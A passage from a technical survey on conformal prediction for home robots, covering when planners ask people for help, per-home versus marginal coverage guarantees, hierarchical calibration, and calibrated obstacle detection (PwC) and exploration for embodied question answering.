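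The rule treats an answer from a four-year-old like any other. If the robot asks which bowl should go in the microwave, halting would delay the task until an adult comes, while a wrong answer could ruin the microwave. Accepting answers only from adults would avoid this, but when a child is alone in the kitchen, the robot would have nobody to ask. The robot may also cut the child off before the end of an answer or misunderstand it. *Calling for Backup* (2026), an experiment with schoolchildren, treats these as separate faults. In the bound, a misunderstood answer has the same effect as a wrong one.

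### Introspective Planning

A planner that asked only when an instruction was ambiguous, and listed only sensible options, would give the person fewer chances to go wrong. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to build one by giving the language model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity. They collected 400 tasks for which a person had marked the valid options, and had the model explain why those options were valid. For each new instruction, the program finds the three most similar tasks by comparing numerical representations of the texts, and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task in the same way.

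The direct prediction version makes the set from the options the model labels as valid, while the conformal version uses a calibrated threshold, as KnowNo does.

Liang and colleagues argue that success and help rates miss some errors. If someone asks for "the soda" and the set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the planner counts as successful, yet its question is a poor one. They therefore also measure:

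- the over-ask rate, which is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot is uncertain;
- the overstep rate, which is the share of confident decisions that are wrong;
- the unsafe rate, which is how often the robot is certain about an unsafe action;
- the exact set rate, which is how often the set contains all the valid options and no others.

The results below come from 200 test scenarios in an extended version of KnowNo's kitchen, with more hazards such as plastic trays and ovens. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models surpassed long ago. The two conformal planners had a target of 85%.

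| Planner | Success | Help rate | Over-ask | Overstep | Unsafe | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Plain prompting | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 2.5% | 73.5% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 1.5% | 58.0% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 93.0% |

KnowNo met its target, within the noise expected from 200 trials, but it asked a question on about half of the instructions that needed none. The introspective examples cut this share to 6.4% while keeping the conformal threshold. The unsafe rates come from one to five scenarios out of 200, too few to rank the planners. Success here means only that the set contains what the person wanted, so all four success rates assume a perfect helper.

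The direct version did best on every measure except the help rate. A low help rate isn't necessarily good, because many of the tasks were ambiguous. But the direct version has no guarantee, so nobody can set its success rate in advance. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and list the performance gap as a limitation of their method. The target explains part of the difference in success, since a planner calibrated to 85% should succeed about 85% of the time. A higher target would close that gap, but the prediction sets would grow and the robot would ask more unnecessary questions.

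Part of the problem is that the conformal version treats the options as mutually exclusive. If a glass tray and a metal tray are both fine for baking, they have to share the model's confidence, so at least one of them gets no more than half. A threshold low enough to keep both lets irrelevant options into the sets for other requests. Liang and colleagues also tried calibrating on combinations of options (32 for five options), but the resulting sets were too large to be useful.

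KnowNo's set contained an unsafe option in 64% of 200 scenarios chosen for their hazards, compared with 6% for the direct version. A careful adult would reject the unsafe option, but a child or someone in a hurry might choose it.

### How people take to being asked

Research on how people use prediction sets is only indirectly relevant. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes a pre-registered experiment in which people classified difficult examples with no help, with a fixed number of likely answers, or with a conformal set. The conformal sets helped, but those people didn't know the answers, whereas someone who asks a robot for her mug knows which one she means. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how people use these sets.

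Studies of robots that ask questions have mostly measured comfort. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people put away household objects in a laboratory furnished as a home, wearing smart glasses through which a robot could see and speak. In one round the participants decided for themselves what to tell the robot, in another it questioned them afterwards, and in a third it asked up to three questions per object while they worked. Eleven participants liked the questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred no questions. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the sense of interruption at an average of 3.20 for questions during the task and 2.28 for questions afterwards, although the difference across all three conditions wasn't statistically significant. A drawback of questions afterwards was that people had to recall what they had done.

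These participants were aged 19 to 33, mostly undergraduates, and each session lasted about an hour. Their tolerance for up to 15 questions in a round of tidying is weak evidence that a parent would tolerate as many in the sixth month of owning the robot. Participants reported little difficulty in answering, but the study didn't check whether their answers were accurate.

Kwon and colleagues ran two studies with people as well as simulations. Participants preferred yes/no questions to open questions that required written answers. They also preferred a long wait followed by several questions in a row to a short wait followed by questions at intervals. This seems to conflict with the tidying study, where participants preferred questions during the task. The results probably differ because Hu and colleagues' robot asked about the object in the person's hand, whereas Kwon and colleagues' participants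 were free to do other work while the robot searched. Kwon and colleagues told participants in their second study that incorrect answers were acceptable, so that study can't provide an error rate either.

*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) cites an older controlled study by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a computer task made people slower, more anxious and more error-prone than interruptions at natural breaks. The errors were in the participants' own work, but a distracted person probably also answers a robot's questions less carefully.

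A robot's questions may also make people less watchful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of a chat assistant, people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and reported less need to double-check the result, but they did not rate the responses as significantly more useful. If the same holds for robots, someone who has just answered a question about peanut butter is less likely to check what the gripper is holding.

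### The price of a question

KnowNo's rule for asking does not account for the burden of interrupting someone. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an assistant on simulated people, penalizes questions by dividing the assistant's accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. By this measure, KnowNo's kitchen planner scores 0.87/1.67, or 0.52, and the version that never asks scores 0.62. The measure in effect counts each question as an extra step, and it leaves out how bad a mistake is.

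Pathak and Krishna also penalize mistakes. They assign a penalty of 1 to a correct action, 3 to a question, and 11 to a wrong action, because someone has to undo it and start again. If every failure in the kitchen counts as a wrong action, the average penalty per task is 4.8 for never asking and 4.3 for KnowNo with a perfect helper. With a helper who errs on 5% of questions, KnowNo's average rises to about 4.6, which removes most of its advantage. If the penalty for a question were 6, never asking would be better unless the mistakes were much more serious, such as putting metal in the microwave.

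The burden of an interruption can also change over time. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), it is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal outweighs that burden. A KnowNo robot that skipped a question for this reason and acted while its prediction set still held two options would lose its guarantee. It would keep the guarantee if it waited to ask until the person reached a natural break, provided the scene hadn't changed in the meantime.

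## Which homes a success rate describes

Coverage of 85% may be an average over all the calibration sets that engineers could have collected, over all the houses where customers could use the robot, or over the requests of a single family. Basic conformal prediction guarantees only the first and broadest of these averages, so it does not guarantee 85% coverage for any one family's requests.

### Three kinds of coverage

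| Coverage | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | nothing | the calibration set and the new scenario |
| Dataset-conditional | the calibration set | the new scenario, in any house |
| Per-home | the calibration set and the house | the new scenario, within that house |

Engineers usually collect one calibration set and keep using its threshold, so they need to know how far the coverage from one set can stray from the marginal figure. Suppose the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution and no two scores tie. The coverage that a calibration set of n scenarios produces then follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Ren and colleagues use this fact to calibrate KnowNo. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

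coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; n + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(n + 1)ε̂⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. ε̂ is the failure level the engineers enter in the threshold formula, and it can be lower than their target ε. Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability δ.

For the 19 calibration scenarios used earlier, v = 3, so the distribution has parameters 17 and 3. Its mean is 17/20, the marginal coverage. But about 24% of such calibration sets give coverage below 0.80, and 1% give coverage below 0.63. With 400 scenarios, 1% of calibration sets give coverage below about 0.81.

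The formula comes from a counting argument in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012). The threshold is the v-th highest calibration score, so coverage falls below 1 − ε only if fewer than v calibration scores are in the highest fraction ε of all possible scores. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, a calibration set contains 60 such scores on average and fewer than 44 less than 1% of the time. An engineer who wants at least 85% coverage with 99% probability therefore sets v to 44, which corresponds to an ε̂ of about 0.11. This raises the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 357th. Average coverage rises to 89%, and the robot asks somewhat more questions.

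The 99% is easy to misread as a measure of the robot's competence. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) criticises several papers on the safety of control systems for this mistake. If the score is 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe run, the prediction set is either "safe" or "safe or crash", and the second set is always right but useless. A calibration procedure can reach 99% coverage by producing the second set often enough, whatever the crash rate. To bound how often a particular robot succeeds, Coppola and Mazo recommend running trials and computing an ordinary binomial confidence interval.

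### A hundred houses

Suppose a company installs its robot in 100 houses. In 85 of them, the prediction set always contains the right answer, and in the other 15 it never does. Coverage over all the houses is 85%, so an 85% guarantee holds, just as it would if coverage were 85% in every house. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about patients. A doctor's 95% prediction intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for everyone else.

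A single trial in each of the 100 houses cannot distinguish the two cases, since both would produce about 85 successes. The engineers would have to repeat the trials in the same houses to see whether the failures recur. Failures are likely to recur when the cause is part of the house, such as a dim kitchen lamp or a set of near-identical mugs. The company's success rate is accurate across the 100 houses, but it does not describe how well the robot works for a family in one of the 15.

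### Four hundred scenarios from eight houses

The Beta formula depends on the number of independent draws. In KnowNo, each draw is a whole scenario, so 400 scenarios are 400 draws. Visiting 400 houses is expensive, so an engineer may be tempted to record 50 scenarios in each of eight houses instead.

In the extreme case, the house alone determines the score, so all 50 scenarios in a house score the same. The 341st smallest of the 400 scores comes from the seventh-easiest house. A ninth house is equally likely to take any rank among the nine, so its score is at or below the threshold with probability 7/9, or 78%. The stricter threshold, the 357th smallest score, comes from the hardest of the eight houses. It covers a new house with probability 8/9, but the probability that it covers at least 85% of all houses is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%, whereas the engineer would have claimed 99%.

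If the house made no difference to the scores, each of the 400 scenarios would count as a separate data point. Real homes fall between the two extremes, and the engineer can tell where only by comparing how much scores vary within houses and between them.

### Calibrating on two levels

Statisticians describe such data with a weaker condition than exchangeability. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use the example of children sampled from classrooms. Their condition, hierarchical exchangeability, requires that neither the order of the groups nor the order of the examples within each group carries any information. For robots, the groups are houses and the examples are scenarios. The houses, including the new one, must be like random draws from one population, and the scenarios within each house must behave as if they were in random order.

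Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, changes only the calculation of the threshold. With m calibration houses, it works as follows:

1. Each house receives a weight of 1/(m + 1), which is divided equally among its scores.
2. The remaining 1/(m + 1) goes to an infinitely high score, which stands in for the new house.
3. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight, counted from the smallest score upwards, reaches 1 − ε.

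With eight houses of 50 scenarios, each score weighs 1/450. Reaching a total weight of 0.85 takes 383 scores, so the threshold is the 383rd smallest score instead of the 341st, which split conformal prediction would use if it pooled all 400 scores. A house with 200 recorded scenarios has no more influence than one with 10. If every house supplies a single scenario, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

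Lee and colleagues prove that coverage for a scenario in a new house is at least 1 − ε, averaged over houses. If no scores tie, coverage is at most 2/(m + 1) above that target, where m is the number of calibration houses. At ε = 0.15, this upper limit exceeds 100% for eight houses, so it is uninformative, but for 50 houses it is less than four percentage points above the target. The limit doesn't depend on the number of scenarios per house. With five houses, the real scores have a total weight of only 5/6, or 0.83, so at ε = 0.15 the threshold is infinite even if the engineer records a million scenarios.

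In a simulation with a target of 80%, Lee and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones by Dunn and colleagues. "Equal weights" drops the infinite score, "one per group" keeps a single random example from each group, and "double conformal" calibrates within groups and then across them, using half of ε at each level. Width is the average length of the prediction intervals, so smaller is better.

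| Method | Coverage, 10 groups of 2 | Width | Coverage, 50 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| Equal weights | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| One per group | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.7 | 96.3% | 6.3 |

Equal weights gave coverage below the target when there were few groups. Keeping one example per group did well on average, but its coverage varied more between calibration sets because it discards most of the data. It is still a reasonable choice for a company that can visit many houses briefly.

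The hierarchical method is cautious when there are few calibration houses. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that with m houses it calibrates at a level (1 − ε)/m above the target, which is 10.6 percentage points for eight houses. They also consider a new house where the robot has already recorded a few scenarios, such as ten in the week since it arrived. The engineer can't simply add these as another calibration house, because their number reflects only how recently the robot arrived. The paper's method removes a randomly chosen house from the calibration set and assigns its number of scenarios to the new house. It uses half of the ten scenarios to adjust the model to the new house and adds scores from the other half to the calibration scores.

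With nine calibration houses of 50 scenarios each, the weight on the infinite score falls only from 0.100 to 0.099, so nearly all the benefit must come from adjusting the model. The method also assumes that the number of scenarios from a house is unrelated to the house's characteristics. This would fail if families whose robots work well use them more and so log more scenarios. The original hierarchical method doesn't need this assumption.

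### Six houses or twenty-nine

Hierarchical conformal prediction still averages over scenarios within the new house. To make a claim about everything the robot does there, engineers can treat each house as one example and score it by its worst scenario, as KnowNo scores a plan by its worst step. Perceive with Confidence, a method for calibrating object detection, also treats each environment as one example.

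Suppose the engineers record 50 scenarios in each house and use the worst score from each house as one calibration example. A finite threshold at ε = 0.15 requires at least six examples, so they need at least six houses. With six, the threshold is the highest of the six scores, and a new house's worst score is at or below it with probability at least 6/7, or about 86%, which meets the marginal coverage target of 0.85.

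The claim is much weaker for the one set of six houses that the engineers actually visited. The number needed for 99% probability over the calibration draw follows in four steps:

1. Set the threshold to the highest of the m worst scores.
2. Call a house hard if its worst score is among the top 15% of the whole population of houses. The threshold covers less than 85% of houses only if the calibration set includes no hard house.
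3. Each randomly drawn house avoids the hard group with probability 0.85, so all m avoid it with probability 0.85ᵐ.
4. This must be at most 0.01. Since 0.85²⁸ is 0.0106 and 0.85²⁹ is 0.0090, the engineers need 29 houses.

This is the Beta formula with v = 1. With six houses, the probability of covering less than 85% of houses is 0.85⁶, or 38%. With 42 houses, the engineers could use the second-highest score instead of the highest and keep their 99% confidence. These counts assume that the new house comes from the same population as the calibration houses.

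This guarantees that in at least 85% of houses, the prediction sets contain the right answer in all 50 scenarios. The guarantee covers only 50 scenarios like those in calibration. Over several years a robot would face thousands, and the worst score among them would tend to be higher. The sets also become large, because the threshold is now the highest of 29 × 50 = 1,450 scores. If the planner gave the right step a confidence of 0.01 even once in calibration, every set includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.01, and the robot might ask about almost everything.

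A less demanding claim allows some misses in each house. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, take a quantile twice, first within each environment and then across environments. With 50 scenarios per house and an allowed miss rate of ε = 0.15, a house's score is the ⌈51 × 0.85⌉ = 44th smallest of its scenario scores. If the engineers want the claim to hold for 90% of houses and have visited 19, the threshold is the ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18th smallest of the 19 house scores. With probability at least 90%, the sets in a new house contain the right answer in at least 85% of its scenarios. The 90% claim requires at least nine visited houses.

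This method requires only that the houses are exchangeable. Scenarios within a house can depend on one another in any way, as when each task in a kitchen leaves the counter in a different state. However, in tests on chemical sensors and species classification, Duchi and colleagues found that the method could produce larger prediction sets than necessary.

### The impossible guarantee

A family would prefer a guarantee for its own kitchen. Building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proved that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution, unless its prediction sets are nearly useless.

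The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the right answer for a particular camera image is the blue mug. The second is identical, except that the right answer for that image and a tiny neighbourhood of images around it is the teapot. The calibration images almost certainly all lie outside that neighbourhood, so the calibration data look the same in both worlds, and the method must treat the image the same way in both. If the method guarantees 85% coverage for every image in every possible world, it must include the teapot about 85% of the time, and by the same reasoning every other answer too.

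With KnowNo's five options, the average set must then contain at least 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 of them. A method can meet the guarantee without looking at the image by listing all five options with probability 0.85 and none otherwise. If the answer is a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, the prediction interval has infinite length with probability at least 0.85.

The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur often enough for an engineer to calibrate on those occurrences alone, but photographs of kitchens practically never repeat exactly. Duchi and colleagues prove a similar result for whole environments. It covers predictions of numbers, with intervals of equal length throughout an environment. It applies when any particular environment is unlikely to have appeared in the calibration data, which is true of most customers' houses.

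Barber and colleagues examined a compromise in which coverage must reach 1 − ε in every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population, without the groups being named beforehand. One way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage target. Suppose ε = 0.15 and the groups must make up at least 10% of houses. If the overall miss rate is at most 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, then even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 15%. This rules out the case of 15 houses that always fail, but it requires 98.5% coverage, which takes at least 66 calibration houses and produces much larger prediction sets. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if inputs never repeat exactly.

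### Groups named in advance

Engineers can get a guarantee for each group of homes if they list the groups before calibrating. Vovk's version of conformal prediction sorts examples into categories and sets each category's threshold using only its own calibration scores. Coverage is then at least 1 − ε in every category. For a home robot, the categories might be flats, terraced houses, detached houses and bungalows, and the customer could enter the type during installation.

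Groups may also overlap, since a home can be both a flat and dimly lit. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard method of calibrating each group separately and using the highest threshold among the groups the new case belongs to. This saves visits because one calibration home can count towards several groups, but homes in several groups get larger prediction sets.

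The number of houses needed grows with the number of groups. If each house contributes its worst score, four house types need 4 × 6 = 24 houses for a marginal coverage of 0.85 in each type, and 4 × 29 = 116 for a 99% probability that each type's threshold, taken separately, reaches that coverage. For a 99% probability that all four thresholds reach it, each may fail with probability at most 0.0025, which takes 37 houses per type, or 148 in total. If 2% of homes are bungalows, a random sample would need about 1,450 houses to include 29 of them. Recruiting bungalows directly avoids this, provided the engineers choose at random among bungalows.

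The categories can also depend on the task, and each can have its own ε. Vovk's example is spam filtering, where deleting a real email does more harm than letting spam through. An engineer could set ε = 0.01 for steps that involve the microwave and 0.15 for fetching drinks. The microwave threshold would then need at least 99 microwave scenarios, each from a different house if the house is the unit.

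Coverage for flats is an average over flats, so it could still fail every time in 15 of every 100 flats. Smaller groups would bring the guarantee closer to the individual house. Barber and colleagues also considered all groups of similar cases at once, such as all houses within some distance of a given house on a few measurements. They measure the richness of such a collection by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way. For three measurements, such as floor area, number of rooms and kitchen brightness, the VC dimension is 4.

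Under some conditions on the model, their method gives nearly the smallest possible prediction sets when the VC dimension is far below mn/(log n)², where m is the minimum group share and n is the number of calibration houses. For groups of at least 10% of houses, that quantity is about 1.1 with 400 houses and about 12 with 10,000. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but a company would probably need thousands of calibration houses before it could promise coverage for "homes like yours" without very large prediction sets.

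## Calibrated perception in new rooms

KnowNo's success guarantee assumes that the robot has listed the objects around it correctly. Engineers can replace part of that assumption with a measured error rate by calibrating the object detector as well as the planner. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot crossing a room without hitting the furniture. The method, PwC, enlarges the detector's boxes by a fixed margin. If new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, then in at least 85% of them the enlarged boxes enclose every obstacle in view, wherever the robot stands.

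### The score of a room

The detector is 3DETR, a neural network that receives a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera and outputs a box around each object it recognises. A planner then looks for a path around the boxes. If the box around a chair is too small, the planner treats the part of the chair outside the box as free floor.

Each calibration example is a whole room in which the engineers know the true position and size of every obstacle. Calibration takes four steps:

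1. Run the detector from each of a fixed set of robot positions in the room.
2. For each position, find the smallest distance by which the predicted boxes must grow on every side so that together they enclose all the true obstacles.
3. Take the largest of these distances as the room's score.
4. Set the threshold from the rooms' scores with KnowNo's 99% Beta correction, which again gives the 357th smallest of 400 scores.

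The score of a room is therefore

U = min q such that A ⊆ Bₛ + q for every position s

where A is the space that the true obstacles occupy, Bₛ is the space inside the boxes predicted from position s, and "+ q" enlarges each box by q on every side.

Suppose a robot views one chair from three positions in a room. From the door, the predicted box leaves out 0.05 m of the chair; from the window, 0.12 m; and from behind the sofa, where only the top of the backrest is visible, 0.60 m. The room's score is the largest of the three, 0.60 m.

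Dixit and colleagues used 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m, with one to five chairs placed at random. The chairs came from 3D-Front, a collection of computer models of real furniture. They ran the detector from the same 2,000 positions in each room. The resulting threshold was 0.73 m (0.75 m in their appendix), so a box that exactly fits a chair 0.5 m wide grows to almost 2 m wide.

### How the robot still finds a path

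Boxes this large make much of the room look blocked at first. PwC recovers floor space with a filter that divides the map into free, occupied and unknown areas. After each new view, an area stays occupied only if both the old map and the new boxes mark it as occupied, and free areas accumulate from view to view.

Using the overlap of the boxes is safe when the box from every position encloses the chair, because the overlap then encloses it too. The overlap shrinks quickly, since 3DETR's errors differ between viewpoints. The planner moves the robot only through free areas and rejects any move that would make a later collision unavoidable. The proof that the robot avoids collisions also requires the robot to know its position accurately and the obstacles to stay still.

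If one box leaves out a chair leg, the map marks the leg's position as free, and the filter can't correct this from later views, even if their boxes are better. The boxes therefore have to be right in every view of a trial, so each room is scored by its worst position.

The filter also cannot remove the margin entirely. If the detector were perfect from every position, all the boxes for a chair would coincide, and their overlap would still be 0.73 m too wide on each side. The boxes around two chairs less than 1.46 m apart would then leave no gap between them. The narrow passages in the physical trials were about 1.8 m wide, which left the robot roughly 0.4 m of free floor. Many gaps around a dining table are narrower, and there the robot would stay safe but fail to get through.

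A better detector reduces the margin, but training it uses up rooms that are also needed for calibration. Dixit and colleagues split their 400 rooms between the two and then ran the robot in simulation.

| Rooms for fine-tuning | Rooms for calibration | Margin | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

With only 100 calibration rooms, the 99% correction requires the 94th smallest score, which is much further into the tail than the 357th of 400. The extra training didn't make up for this difference. None of the three versions had a collision.

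### Obstacles outside the camera's view

The camera has a 70° field of view and a range of 1 m to 5 m, so it usually sees only part of the room. If the score counted every chair behind the robot as a detection error, the margin would be very large. In their appendix on limited field of view, Dixit and colleagues therefore exclude obstacles that are not visible from a given position, so the detector's guarantee covers only visible obstacles. Unseen parts of the room stay unknown on the map, and the planner keeps the robot out of them.

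Both of these protections can miss a half-hidden chair. If the calibration counts the chair as hidden while its front legs are in view, the score doesn't require the boxes to enclose the legs, and the map may show them as free floor. The definition of "visible" therefore has to include partly hidden objects.

The calibration also has to cover the directions the camera can point. Dixit and colleagues describe the robot's state by its position and velocity, without a heading. A home robot that turns its head would need a sample of both positions and directions, and the perception error in its worst view would probably be larger.

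### Why the worst position defeats closed-loop shift

Calibrating a detector can cause closed-loop shift because it changes where the robot goes. Suppose engineers drive the robot through the calibration rooms using its original boxes, record the views and find that a margin of 0.12 m is enough. With the larger boxes, the planner takes a wider path around the chair and passes behind the sofa, where the box leaves out 0.60 m of the object. The margin was large enough for the original paths but not for the new one. Recording new views with the new margin doesn't guarantee that the next margin will be large enough, because it may change the paths again.

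PwC's score doesn't depend on the path. Any path visits some of the sampled positions, and the largest error on it can't exceed the largest error over all of them:

error on the path ≤ score of the room ≤ threshold

The second inequality holds in at least 85% of new rooms. The engineers can therefore change the planner later without calibrating again. Strictly, the argument covers only the 2,000 sampled positions, or one for every 0.03 m² of floor. But PwC's planner builds its paths from the same sample, and a view from between two sampled positions is unlikely to differ much from the view at the nearest one.

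Dixit and colleagues compared PwC with a baseline, CP-avg, that averages over positions. It sets the margin so that the boxes are right in 85% of all pairs of a room and a position. Its margin was only 0.02 m (0.05 m in the appendix), for two reasons:

- A trial consists of many views. If each of ten views were right with probability 0.85, independently of the others, all ten would be right only 0.85¹⁰ = 20% of the time. Views of the same room resemble one another, so the real figure is higher, but it is still below 85%.
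- An average gives little weight to rare positions. If the view is bad from 100 of the 2,000 positions, the average changes by 5 percentage points, but a robot whose path runs behind the sofa may pass through most of those 100.

Dixit and colleagues tested PwC and CP-avg in 100 new simulated rooms. At every value of ε they tried, the share of trials in which the map showed part of an obstacle as free was below ε for PwC and above ε for CP-avg. They also changed the planner, giving the remaining distance to the goal ten times more weight relative to the distance already travelled. They measured the shift as the divergence between the positions visited and those sampled for calibration.

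| Method | Weight on remaining distance | Shift | Obstacle marked as free | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-avg | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| CP-avg | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| PwC | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| PwC | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

Map errors increased with shift for both methods, but PwC's error rate stayed far below the 15% it allows. CP-avg's collisions fell even though its map got worse, because a path straight to the goal may happen to avoid the part of the chair that is missing from the map. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that a detector is well calibrated.

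### Thirty layouts of chairs

The physical test used a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in an 8 m by 8 m room. Dixit and colleagues arranged four to eight chairs in 30 layouts, including clusters, narrow passages and goals hidden behind furniture, and ran both methods in each with the thresholds from simulation. PwC stayed safe in 27 of 30 trials (90%). CP-avg marked part of an obstacle as free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

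The comparison between the methods is convincing. However, 27 successes out of 30 don't confirm the 85% target, because the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 98% and the true rate could be well below 85%.

The test rooms had new layouts and eight chairs whose shapes appeared in neither the training nor the calibration data, and the robot used a real camera instead of a simulated one. Dixit and colleagues propose treating sensor errors as part of a room, so that each calibration room includes its own random errors from each position. This extends the guarantee to a noisy camera, but only if the simulated errors follow the same distribution as the real ones.

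The number of chairs was also partly new, since the calibration rooms had at most five. If every calibration room had three chairs, and each chair independently had the same probability of needing more than the threshold, 85% coverage for three chairs would mean 0.85² = 72% for six. PwC's result shows no sign of such a large loss, although 30 trials couldn't rule it out.

As in calibration, every obstacle was a chair, the room was the same size, and nothing moved. A home also contains glass tables, trailing cables, open dishwasher doors and people. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) points out that people's movements can depend on what the robot does. Unseen chair shapes are a real test of the detector, but the calibration set already held a wide variety of chairs, so a new chair could plausibly count as another draw from the same distribution, while a dishwasher door could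 not.

### A glass table that the detector misses

Suppose the robot enters a living room with two chairs and a glass coffee table, and 3DETR puts boxes around the chairs but none around the table. To enclose the table, the nearest chair's box would have to grow by, say, 2 m. The room's score is therefore at least 2 m, which is above the threshold of 0.73 m, so the room counts as a failure. If 3DETR had detected nothing, there would be no box to enlarge and the score would be infinite.

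The guarantee allows up to 15% of rooms to fail, including rooms like these, but it holds only if the calibration rooms contained such misses as often as the homes do. PwC's rooms contained only chairs. Suppose that 30% of living rooms have a glass table that the detector always misses, and that the rest fail at the average rate the calibration predicts, about 11%. The failure rate would then be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.11, or about 38%, and coverage would be 62% instead of at least 85%.

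Adding rooms with glass tables to the calibration set would make the guarantee valid, but the robot would be useless because the boxes would cover most of a living room. About 120 of the 400 rooms would then have scores of 2 m or more. The threshold is the 357th smallest score, so it can stay near 0.73 m only if at most 43 rooms contain a miss. With 120, it would rise to 2 m or more. Only a detector or sensor that can detect glass can lower the threshold again.

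Some methods account for missing predictions. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which calibrates forecasts of where objects will move, gives a calibration example an infinite score if a required prediction is missing. In use, the robot treats an object with a missing prediction as if it could be anywhere on the floor. This works for objects the robot already has a record of, but if it has never detected the glass table, it won't flag the table's prediction as missing.

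Other methods leave missed objects out of the score. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to predict how wrong each detected box is likely to be, then calibrate the result on images from three standard datasets. At about 90% coverage, their intervals for the box edges were 46–54% narrower than those of earlier methods. The score compares a predicted box with the true one, so a missed object has no score, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how often objects are missed.

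The same study applies the idea to the margin around obstacles, which addresses PwC's problem with narrow gaps. The network uses 20 features, such as the width of the passage, to set a separate margin for each point on the path, and calibration adds a constant. Kumar and colleagues tested it in simulation with hidden obstacles, errors in the robot's estimate of its position and a laser scanner that missed 18.8% of glass surfaces. The robot succeeded in 91.5% of trials, and its paths were 4.5% longer than those of a planner without margins. With a single conformal margin, it succeeded in 87.8% of trials and its paths were 12.2% longer.

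The calibration examples are points on a path, so coverage is an average over points, as in CP-avg, and doesn't guarantee that the whole path is safe. The tests covered five maps, and the comparison method used one threshold for all maps and fault levels. Kumar and colleagues kept the calibration data separate from the test data, but they don't appear to report results for a map or fault that was absent from calibration.

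### Answering questions about a home

Robots also use conformal prediction to decide when to stop exploring. In embodied question answering, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building, receives a question such as "Is the stove turned off?" and explores until it can answer. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) calibrates when the robot stops.

At each stop the robot takes a picture, and a vision-language model gives a confidence for each of four possible answers. It also rates how relevant the picture is to the question. An answer's score in that view is

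relevance × (1 − confidence)

plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The score of a whole run is the highest score that the right answer gets in any view, so the calibration again uses the worst case. The robot keeps every answer whose score has stayed at or below the threshold in all views so far, and stops when one answer is left.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6, ignoring the constant. In the hallway, the model is 90% confident that the stove is on, but the picture's relevance is only 0.1. "On" scores 0.01 and "off" scores 0.09, both below the threshold, so both answers stay. In the kitchen, the relevance is 0.9 and the model is 95% confident that the stove is off. "Off" scores 0.05 and "on" scores 0.86, so only "off" remains and the robot stops. Without the relevance factor, a confident guess in the hallway could have removed the right answer. Ren and colleagues saw the model make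 such guesses when the robot faced an empty wall.

Closed-loop shift doesn't arise here, because the prediction set determines only when the robot stops, not where it goes. Until then, the robot follows the path it would have taken in calibration, as long as the engineers keep the same exploration program. Ren and colleagues suggest using the set to guide exploration in future, for example by sending the robot to places where a lost object might be. What the robot sees would then depend on the threshold, and calibration would need something like PwC's score over all positions.

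The right answer is guaranteed to remain among the robot's candidate answers in at least a share 1 − ε of all runs, but this guarantee doesn't apply separately to the runs that end with a single answer. If ε = 0.15 and the robot reaches a single answer in half of its runs, all the failures could occur in that half, and 30% of its single answers would be wrong. When time runs out with several answers left, or when no answer is left, the robot gives its best guess without any guarantee.

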